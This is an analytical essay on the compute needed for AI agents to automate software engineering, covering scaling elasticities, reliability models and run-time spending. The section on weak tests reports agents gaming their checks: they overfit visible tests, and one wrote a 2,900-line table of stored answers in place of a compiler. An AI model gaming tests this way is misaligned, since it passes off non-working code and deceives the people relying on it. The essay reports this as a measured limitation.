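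In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit tenfold, to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The card could read that much data about ten times a second, but its own memory holds only 24 gigabytes. Byrnes kept his original probabilities. Another researcher, Jacob Cannell, argues that training such a system would take about 1,000 graphics cards, because of memory rather than computing speed.

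All of this depends on algorithms that nobody has found. Byrnes asks what hardware would be enough about three years after researchers learn how to build such a system, and he is quite confident that learning how will take important new ideas. He worries most that researchers might miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with far more hardware.

If he is right, training could take little computing power too. Running a brain for twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-3's training used. No result so far counts strongly for or against this, because no current system uses the algorithm he has in mind. His argument is a reason to think human-level programming is possible on very little hardware, but it doesn't help a company decide how much hardware to buy for the methods it has.

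### Extending the trend from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used language models' benchmark scores instead of comparisons with the brain. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes, up to GPT-3, on the same benchmarks. Finnveden related their scores to how well each model predicted text, which improves smoothly with compute, and extended the curves to larger models. Scores on most benchmarks also improved smoothly, but arithmetic scores did not.

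In a later summary, he wrote that if progress continued as before, about 10²⁷ FLOP might be enough to match the error rates of paid online workers on the benchmarks most like predicting the next word. That was about 3,000 times GPT-3's training compute. In two follow-up posts, Finnveden (2023) added newer models, including GPT-4, though he had GPT-4's scores on only a few of the benchmarks.

This forecast looks about right in effective compute. GPT-4 came close to human scores on several tests of this kind with between 5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms. In raw compute, Finnveden's figure was about 50 times too high.

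Epoch AI later measured how reliable such extrapolations are. When it predicted scores on two large collections of tests for models with ten times more compute, the average error was six percentage points. Errors grew when it extrapolated further. It also needed data from models that had already made some progress, because scores can stay near the bottom for a long time and then rise steeply.

The larger problem is that the tests covered language, general knowledge and simple reasoning, but not software engineering. The human scores also often came from people with little reason to try hard. An estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for the compute needed to replace a company's engineers would have been too low, because effective compute is now at least 2,000 times that and agents still can't do the whole job.

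### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where OOM stands for order of magnitude, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether transformative AI would be possible if everyone in 2020 suddenly had a trillion times more computing power but no better methods.

He thought it very likely would, and sketched five projects that might succeed, though only one of them needed to. One would train an enormous agent on a huge range of games. Another would organize many copies of a giant language model into something like a bureaucracy. The others would simulate evolution, engineering experiments, and a scanned human brain.

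A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, so the argument sets a rough upper limit. Someone who is 90% sure that twelve orders of magnitude are enough has to spread that 90% over amounts below the limit. Unless they have a special reason to put nearly all of it on the last two or three orders of magnitude, they should put a fair share on the first six. Cotra gave 65% of her weight to estimates whose medians are below the same limit, and Kokotajlo thought she should have been more confident.

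By the table's figures, effective compute has risen by seven to ten of the twelve orders of magnitude. Within that range, AI mastered programming contests but did not replace engineers. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's limit but does not confirm it. Effective compute is also a poor substitute for the hardware he imagined, because better training methods reduce the compute a language model needs but do not supply the operations needed to simulate evolution or a brain. Nobody can run those simulations today, so that part of his argument remains untested.

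### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast based on what it calls the Direct Approach. The idea is that if a model's writing is so much like an expert's that a judge can't tell them apart over the length of a scientific paper, the model can probably do the expert's work. Epoch AI then uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, to estimate the compute this would take:

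L = E + 306 / N⁰·³⁴ + 411 / D⁰·²⁸

L measures how badly the model predicts human text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The difference L − E determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from human writing.

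A rough calculation with Epoch AI's central values turns this into a compute requirement. The model's text has to fool a human judge for about 21,000 tokens. Epoch AI guesses that an ideal judge would be about 53 times as quick and would need only 400 tokens. If the judge wants odds of ten to one, the evidence required is ln 10, or about 2.3, so L − E can be at most 2.3 / 400, or about 0.006 per token. Achieving this takes roughly 10³⁴ FLOP with the combination of model size and data that uses the least compute.

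Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because automating good reasoning may take less computing power than imitating people so closely. The result, 10³⁴ FLOP, is nine orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP, about the largest training run at the time. Epoch AI therefore cut that gap to five-sevenths of nine orders of magnitude, which lowers the estimate to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The factor of 53 came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, who called it perhaps the most subjective number in the calculation.

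These requirements assume the methods of 2023, so only improvements since then count. If methods improved three- to tenfold a year, the systems of 2026 have the equivalent of 7 × 10²⁸ to 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2023 methods, which is below the lowered figure by a factor of 10 to 400. Epoch AI's model also gave 2029 as its median date for transformative AI, and it is too early to judge either estimate.

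The bound held for programming contests, but it was loose, since AI won them with much less effective compute. One reason is that winning doesn't require writing code the way a person would. The system that beat the AtCoder finalists solved two problems that none of them could, so a judge who knew this could easily have told its programs from theirs. Reinforcement learning rewards code that works, whether or not it resembles a person's, so a bound based on imitation may be a poor guide to how much compute a model needs to learn skills that a computer can score. The bound is more relevant to work with no automatic test, where human examples are still one of the main sources a model can learn from.

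## How programming ability grows with training compute

By 2025, models could program well enough to have measurable time horizons, so researchers could study directly how much the horizon lengthens as compute rises. Forecasters no longer had to rely on comparisons with the brain or on the difficulty of imitating text.

Whitfill and colleagues compared OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 with its models' time horizons and found that the two grew at almost the same rate. But OpenAI's methods also improved over those years, and some of the gain came from them. The trend therefore doesn't show that ten times the compute alone would make the horizon ten times as long.

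### Two families of models

To isolate the effect of compute, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in almost nothing else. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came close, because each family includes several sizes built with nearly the same methods. Meta trained all three Llama models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on the same text.

The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For the Qwen models they inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They ended up with 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, and fitted this equation to them:

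ln(time horizon) = constant + e × ln(training compute)

The constant differs for each family on each benchmark, so a family with better methods sits higher on the chart. The slope e, which is the elasticity, is the same for all of them and is estimated at about 0.454.

A single slope fitted the data well. The researchers report a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906, where 1 would mean that the points for every family and benchmark lay exactly on straight lines with the same slope. However, the largest models have shorter horizons than the line predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained its largest Llama model on no more text than its smallest, which is an inefficient way to use that much compute. To correct for this, the researchers calculated how well each model should predict text, and then the least compute that could have achieved the same result. This correction raised R² to 0.949.

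A curve that can bend fits better still, with an R² of 0.972, and it bends downward, so each tenfold increase in compute buys less than the one before. An extra parameter nearly always improves a fit, so this is weak evidence. But the consequences would be large if the bend were real. The curve is

ln(time horizon) = constant + b × (Cᵖ − 1) / p

where C is compute and the fitted p is negative. As C grows, Cᵖ shrinks towards zero and the horizon approaches a fixed limit, which no amount of compute can raise.

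Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their evidence decisive, since it comes from only two model families. Neither family contains a reasoning model, and the largest Llama model is from roughly the same generation as GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes according to Lee. Applying the 0.454 figure to agents that can do a week of work therefore extrapolates far beyond the models it came from.

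### From a working week to a working year

With an elasticity of 0.454, multiplying effective compute by 10 multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 (10^0.454). Doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute.

Suppose the best agents have a horizon of 40 hours, which is a working week, and an employer wants 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The horizon has to become 50 times as long:

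orders of magnitude needed = log₁₀(2,000 / 40) / 0.454 = 1.70 / 0.454 ≈ 3.7

That is about 5,500 times the effective compute, although part of the increase can come from better methods. If the elasticity were 0.35, the same step would take nearly five orders of magnitude more effective compute.

The choice of target matters even more. Going from a 40-hour horizon to Jurkovic's horizon for a superhuman coder, a month and a half (about 250 working hours), takes 1.8 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Reaching Lifland's horizon of ten years (20,000 working hours) takes almost six orders of magnitude more.

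### The cost of reliability

An agent with a 50% horizon of a year would still fail half of its year-long jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out what higher success rates require, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A long task is a series of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. If the chance of failure is the same for every hour of human working time, success falls off like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. On a task that takes a person t hours,

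success rate = 2^(−t/h)

For an agent to succeed at a task 99% of the time, its 50% horizon, h, has to be ln 2 / −ln 0.99, or about 69, times as long as the task. For week-long jobs, that is a horizon of about 2,800 hours. At an elasticity of 0.454, doing these jobs 99% of the time takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing them half the time.

Ord's model also predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but METR has measured larger ratios. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Claude Opus 4.5's were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

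The table gives the extra effective compute, in orders of magnitude, that an agent needs to go from 50% success to a higher rate on tasks of the same length. The number in brackets is the agent's required 50% horizon divided by the task length. The values in the last two columns come from drawing METR's logistic curve through each model's two measured horizons and extending it.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | With GPT-5's curve | With Opus 4.5's curve |
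|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 (3.1×) | 1.6 (5.5×) | 2.3 (11×) |
| 90% | 1.8 (6.6×) | 2.6 (15×) | 3.6 (43×) |
| 99% | 4.0 (69×) | 5.4 (280×) | 7.5 (2,600×) |

Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026. As he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the analyst Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter equals 1 when the failure rate is constant. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, which means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. With a shape parameter of 0.6, an agent needs a 50% horizon about 1,200 times as long as the task to succeed 99% of the time. Lengthening the horizon that much takes nearly seven orders of magnitude more effective compute.

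METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. That difference alone changes the compute estimate by 2.9 orders of magnitude, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Any compute estimate for near-perfect reliability should therefore span several orders of magnitude.

It also isn't clear that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve as a failure rate that falls during each task. Running each task twice helps distinguish these explanations. If an agent fails at random at a constant rate, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on an equally hard two-hour task. If it always solves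 some tasks and never solves others, the second run always has the same result as the first.

METR's data lie between these cases. In an analysis that Zhao cites, repeated runs of a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Another analysis found that the horizon for four successes in a row is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter. So agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. More compute would then have to give the model abilities it lacks, not just make it more careful, and this makes the compute needed for 99% reliability harder to predict from task length.

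Matching human programmers may not require a 99% success rate, though. Hamilton's shape parameter for people is about 0.37, well below that of the agents. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore succeed more often on very long tasks but less often on very short ones. METR's human testers did not have near-perfect success rates, so a fair comparison with programmers should use a lower threshold.

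### Why horizons have grown faster than the elasticity predicts

An elasticity measured on two families of small and large models should also explain how fast the best models improved over time. Whitfill and colleagues derive the relation: the growth rate of the horizon equals the elasticity times the combined growth rate of training compute and methods. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold. Then

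growth of horizon = 0.454 × ln(4.5 × 3.5) ≈ 1.25 a year

and the horizon doubles every ln 2 / 1.25 years, or 6.6 months. METR measured 196 days, a little under six and a half months, for the years to 2025.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 3.5 was itself derived from the elasticity and METR's trend. Epoch AI's older estimate of threefold yearly progress is a fairer test because it comes from different data. Combined with the elasticity, it gives a doubling time of seven months, which is also consistent with METR's trend.

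It fails on recent models. The 3.6-month doubling that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 makes the horizon ten times as long each year. To produce that with an elasticity of 0.454, effective compute would have to grow 160-fold a year instead of 16-fold. If effective compute has kept growing 16-fold, the elasticity must have risen to about 0.84. The difference matters a great deal to a company deciding how much hardware to buy:

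| Increase in effective compute | 40-hour horizon becomes, at 0.454 | 40-hour horizon becomes, at 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 110 hours | 280 hours |
| 100× | 320 hours | 1,900 hours |
| 1,000× | 920 hours | 13,000 hours |

At 0.84, going from a working week to a working year takes two orders of magnitude instead of 3.7.

One explanation is that companies were scaling up reinforcement learning from such a tiny share of training compute that they could multiply it many times over without spending much more in total. Ord estimated in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would multiply the cost a millionfold. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forum post, uses this idea to predict that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable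 share of spending. Two years of the faster doubling would then leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise be, with no lasting change in how ability grows with compute.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the prediction covers another year. If the slowdown comes, 0.454 will be more accurate than 0.84 for the next few orders of magnitude of training compute.

Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to past data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checking how well each predicted results over the following six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best forecasts for METR's horizons (on a logarithmic scale), Epoch AI's general capability index and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved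 two to three times as fast as the others.

A fourth measure, based on a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the pattern is consistent with the acceleration depending on what companies train models to do.

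Epoch AI's analysis can't isolate the cause, because reinforcement learning, reasoning before answering and the use of more compute at run time all arrived within a few months of each other. Part of the apparent rise to 0.84 may therefore come from letting models think for longer, which uses run-time compute rather than training compute.

AI may also be speeding up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster compute growth did not cause the speed-up and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI, though it stressed that this share is very uncertain. If methods are improving faster, effective compute is growing faster too, and the elasticity may not have changed.

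The timing limits how much of the speed-up AI research tools can explain. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already noted that the trend might have quickened in 2024, when these tools were much less useful to researchers. The case for a further speed-up since then rests partly on unreleased models. The commentator Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

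In early 2026, measurement error also looked like a serious possibility. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that 80% horizons, which depend more on short tasks, seemed to have returned to their old, slower trend. That objection has weakened, because Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. This is about nine times the figure for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier, although METR revised its tasks in between.

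GPT-4 and GPT-5, released before and after the change, give another check. In the AI Futures Project's model, effective compute rose by four orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 137, or 34-fold, so the implied elasticity is 0.38. If effective compute had instead grown at the usual 16-fold a year, it would have risen by a little under three orders of magnitude between the two releases, which implies an elasticity of 0.53. Both figures are much closer to 0.454 than to 0.84, even though GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4 is not.

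The low-base explanation therefore seems the most likely for 2024 and 2025, and AI's help in research is a plausible reason why the pace has held up since. 0.454 looks like the safer assumption if companies use more compute in much the same way as today, while 0.84 looks more fitting if they keep finding something new to scale.

### What else a tenfold increase buys

A company can also use more effective compute to run faster agents, or more of them. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers AI systems that already match top experts. He guesses that each tenfold increase allows three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, and improves the quality of each copy by the equivalent of moving up twentyfold in a profession's ranking, for example from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th.

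For abilities beyond the best humans, Greenblatt prefers to measure progress in standard deviations of ability among people in the profession, and he estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about 1.2. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, and he thinks it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on the programming contest site Codeforces, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Cruder comparisons, with human brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero, suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations. He says the error bars are huge.

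Greenblatt supposes that the best few researchers at an AI company are about three standard deviations above its median employee. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, AI would cross that gap with 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or about 300 times as much. The company could also run about 16 times as many copies, each 1.7 times as fast. The extra copies would help it reach the automated coder milestone, which allows only 5% of a company's compute for running the AI. Speed increases much less than the number of copies, so a company that needed agents thirty times as fast as its best engineer would have to give up some of the other gains.

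Greenblatt's figures probably overstate how quickly more compute would improve an agent at an engineer's whole job. Their weak point is the evidence from exams and contests. AI has already beaten the world's best contest programmers but still fails at most half-day tasks inside OpenAI, so a gain of one standard deviation on Codeforces evidently doesn't correspond to an equal gain in engineering.

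### Whether any amount of compute would be enough

Some researchers reject the idea that any amount of training compute would be enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He works instead on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. One of his arguments is that a language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance e of taking the answer off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. The half-life model has the same form, but measures length in hours instead of tokens.

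The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples. He thinks more data and compute cover more cases but do not remove this weakness, so AI also needs explicit, rule-based reasoning.

LeCun's formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent, but it doesn't determine the error rate e. Agents run their programs, read the error messages and correct their mistakes, so a wrong token rarely ends the attempt. Between GPT-4 and the best models of late 2026, the horizon grew from four minutes to 40 hours, which in the half-life model means that the failure rate per hour of work fell about 600-fold. This growth is also evidence against the bending curve and its limit. If the horizon were approaching a limit, its growth should have slowed as effective compute rose, but it sped up.

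Marcus and LeCun could fairly answer that the methods changed. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that better text prediction explains little of the progress since GPT-4, and an agent that uses a compiler and a test suite already combines a neural network with rule-based software. They may well be right that the methods of 2022 would never have been enough at any scale. Nobody will pay to test that, and companies that buy more compute also keep changing their methods. But the broader claim, that scaling language models can't produce a skilled programmer whatever the training methods and tools, has become hard to defend for work that a computer can check.

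The doubts have more support for other work. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. There seems to be no published elasticity for such tasks.

The closest substitute is a rough calculation from the success rates that OpenAI published for its own research tasks. If OpenAI's effective compute grew at its usual pace, it increased about fivefold between March and October 2026. In the rough fits described earlier, the 50% horizon rose from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours over that period, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, for an elasticity of about 0.15. At 0.15, raising the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to eight hours would take roughly ten orders of magnitude more effective compute, which is more than any company could buy.

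That is probably the sceptics' best number, but it covers only seven months and depends on extending a curve well beyond its data. Such a plateau can also end abruptly. On METR's benchmark, the best 80% horizon was 20 minutes before GPT-5 and only 27 minutes with Opus 4.5, then reached four hours within months.

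## How programming ability grows with compute spent on each task

A company can get better programs from an existing model by using more compute to run it on each task. The extra compute can go to more attempts, longer reasoning or more agents, but something has to pick out the correct work, and the quality of that check often limits the result more than the hardware does.

### Many attempts at one problem

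In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind had a model write up to a million programs for each contest problem. They discarded the programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behavior and submitted at most ten. METR (2026) quotes their results in a review of ways to measure agents: the model solved close to 0% of problems with a single attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

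Between the last two figures, each tenfold increase in attempts added about five percentage points. If the gain per tenfold increase stayed the same, a pattern called log-linear scaling, going from 30% to 80% would take ten billion times as many attempts.

A single problem behaves differently. If each attempt independently has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

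1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after about 460. The log-linear pattern comes from combining problems of different difficulty. A model might solve some problems one time in ten and others one time in ten thousand, so each tenfold increase in attempts lets it solve another group. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which METR also quotes, found this kind of growth over four orders of magnitude of attempts.

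Repeated attempts seem to be an efficient way to raise an agent's success rate when a perfect test can identify correct solutions. An agent that completes half of its week-long tasks would complete 99% of them with seven independent attempts at each. Under the half-life model in the previous section, reaching 99% through training takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. In the repeated runs that Zhao cites, all runs had the same result for 83% of tasks. If pairs of attempts agreed that often on tasks with an average success rate of 50%, a second attempt would raise the rate to about 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent. A rough model in which the chance of success varies from task to task (a beta distribution fitted to the 83%) gives 70% after seven attempts and 85% after a hundred. Using a hundred times the run-time compute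 to reach 85% is still reasonable, since the previous section's curves imply that training a model to that level takes about 25 to 630 times as much effective compute (1.4 to 2.8 orders of magnitude).

### Tests that let wrong programs through

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much a model's score can depend on choosing well among its attempts. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, a specialized version of OpenAI's o1 model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem, and hand-written rules determined which ones to submit. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the system scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000, the same model scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because the contest's own tests could now be used to find the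 best programs.

Few programming jobs come with tests as good as a contest's. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are right, and 2% of the wrong ones also pass the tests. About two wrong programs pass for every right one, so a company that picks a passing program at random gets a correct one only about a third of the time. Making a thousand times as many attempts doesn't change that share. Tests that let through only 0.1% of the wrong programs would raise it to 91%.

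This gets worse when agents can see the tests while they work, because they can write code to fit them. *SpecBench* compares agents' results on visible and hidden tests in 30 tasks, ranging from a data-format parser to an operating system kernel. All the leading agents passed essentially all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In place of a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the test inputs to stored answers.

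When a task has no automatic test, the usual substitutes are a majority vote among the attempts or a second model that scores them. Brown and colleagues found that results from both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Much of the work that agents still fail at, such as designing a useful evaluation, has no automatic test. More attempts are therefore unlikely to help much with this work unless people choose among them, and people can't read thousands of designs.

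### Longer reasoning and more agents

A model that reasons for longer can do some of the checking itself. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 396 points on the same olympiad problems with the normal 50 submissions and no hand-written selection rules. On some problems, o3 wrote a slow but simple program and compared its output with the output of a faster program before submitting the faster one. OpenAI still sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that o3 had used the most compute to write.

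This kind of self-checking depends on the model having learned during training to detect its own mistakes. It also requires something to check against, such as a simple program that confirms the answer to a contest problem. No such program can confirm that a customer wanted a feature.

Running many agents at once mainly saves time, and only on work that divides cleanly. If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence, n agents finish it faster by a factor of

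1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, 100 agents are about nine times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than ten times as fast. The formula also leaves out the effort of splitting up the work and combining the results, which was Cotra's main worry about teams of agents.

A company that runs 100 agents pays for all 100, even if they speed up the work by much less than 100 times. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and later joined OpenAI, ran about 100 agents in parallel, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. The $1.3 million bill works out to about $13,000 per agent per month, roughly half the pay of an engineer on $300,000 a year.

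### Rebuilding whole programs

Most coding benchmarks give a model only $1 to $10 of compute per task, even when a person would need weeks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, developed with METR, allows far more. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and test its work against example cases. The new program must match the original's output exactly on every test, including those hidden from the agent, which on average make up about a third of the tests.

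These are close to ideal conditions for run-time compute. The AI can run the original program to check what the right behavior is, and a program that only memorizes examples will fail the hidden tests. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. It estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they did not solve the task under the benchmark's strict rule.

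Larger budgets did not let models solve every task. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All three reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. One run on a large task, which presumably failed too, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. When the models failed a task, they still typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

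Epoch AI has since raised the usual limit on its public leaderboard from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens per attempt. It warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones, because it also dropped the small programs, used fewer programming languages and limited each attempt to seven days. We therefore can't separate the effect of the larger budget from the effects of the other changes.

Models may also have seen the original programs' code during training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs they did not seem to have memorized and failed to rebuild some they had memorized. Epoch AI still can't rule out that memorization helped.

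### An agent's bill and an engineer's

The agent's attempt at the gotree task cost $251 at mid-2026 prices. For the same task, 2 to 17 weeks of an engineer's time would cost $12,000 to $102,000, at the $150 an hour that METR uses as the wage for skilled work.

If the agent succeeds half the time, slightly less often than Opus 4.7 did across the benchmark, and a perfect test catches the failures, the average cost of a success is

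cost per attempt / success rate = $251 / 0.5 ≈ $500

That is between 0.5% and 4% of the engineer's cost. Redwood Research says that leading models in general cost roughly 3% as much as people on tasks at the models' 50% horizon.

The comparison changes once the employer has to check the work and deal with failures. Suppose an engineer spends a day, or $1,200, reviewing the agent's program. If it is wrong, the employer gives the whole job to an engineer, since a second attempt by the agent would probably fail as well. The average cost is then

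$251 + $1,200 + 0.5 × $12,000 ≈ $7,500

if the engineer needs two weeks, and about $52,000 if the engineer needs 17. The employer saves 38% or 49%, not 96% or more. Making the agent free would save only another $251, whereas raising its success rate from 50% to 80% would save at least $3,600.

Rebuilding a program also suits an outsider unusually well. An engineer who already knows a company's code would finish many jobs there much faster than the time estimates imply. METR says its own task lengths reflect how long the work would take a new hire or a freelancer with little background knowledge.

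### When a person becomes the better buy

Many programming tasks have no single moment of success. Code can always run a little faster, so the useful comparison is how much improvement each extra dollar buys. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for such tasks. If agent(x) and human(x) are the improvements that each achieves with a budget of x dollars, then

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which agent(x) ≥ human(x)

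The agent is the better value up to that budget, after which the person is. The measure is based on the assumption that agents' gains shrink faster than people's as spending rises, which earlier experiments support.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contributors told METR that six of their records took 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record, which gave 10 hours per 1%. METR raised this to 16 because the model had underestimated the effort behind the records that the contributors described. At $150 an hour, a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 of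 human labor.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. It reran their solutions many times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that keeps its best result may only be keeping its luckiest. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. For the two strongest, METR also calculated the horizon under other assumptions about what a 1% speedup costs in human labor:

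| Human labor cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The result depends heavily on the estimate of human effort. Raising that estimate from $1,000 to $2,500 lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 27-fold and reverses the order of the two models. The middle row may overstate the agents' performance, because it counts some changes that the competition's maintainer would reject as too brittle. The changes he would accept account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

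The shape of the agents' curves is more dependable than the dollar figures. For $10,000, people would achieve a speedup of about 4%, while Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. METR compares the work to picking apples, where an agent that can reach only the low branches quickly picks the apples there, and sending it back adds little. Both agents spent much of their effort making small changes to settings, and GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants.

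The agents also used experiments wastefully. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. The two contributors, who had 25 records between them, each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. METR expects that a better setup would make the agents cheaper to run but wouldn't increase their largest speedups much.

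METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. It also measured agents working alone, although most companies have engineers and agents work together.

### Spending inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers work that way. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI, the median researcher used over $600 of run-time compute a day on coding agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Both figures are at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs may be lower. If a researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day, the median researcher's agents cost about half as much as the researcher, and the agents of the researcher at the 90th percentile cost about six times as much.

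Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. In June, agent hours had only just passed human hours. The gap between typical and heavy users suggests that many people have not yet learned how to keep several agents running. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people seem comfortable with many agents, while most use them sparingly.

The median was about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, judging by OpenAI's chart. Growing from $50 to $600 in four or five months means doubling about every five weeks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* likewise reports that the researchers' spending was recently doubling about monthly.

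Monthly doubling can't continue for long. Another year of it would raise the median from $600 to about $2.5 million a day per researcher. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Use by OpenAI's researchers can grow faster than that for a time, but only if the company takes compute from customers, training or experiments.

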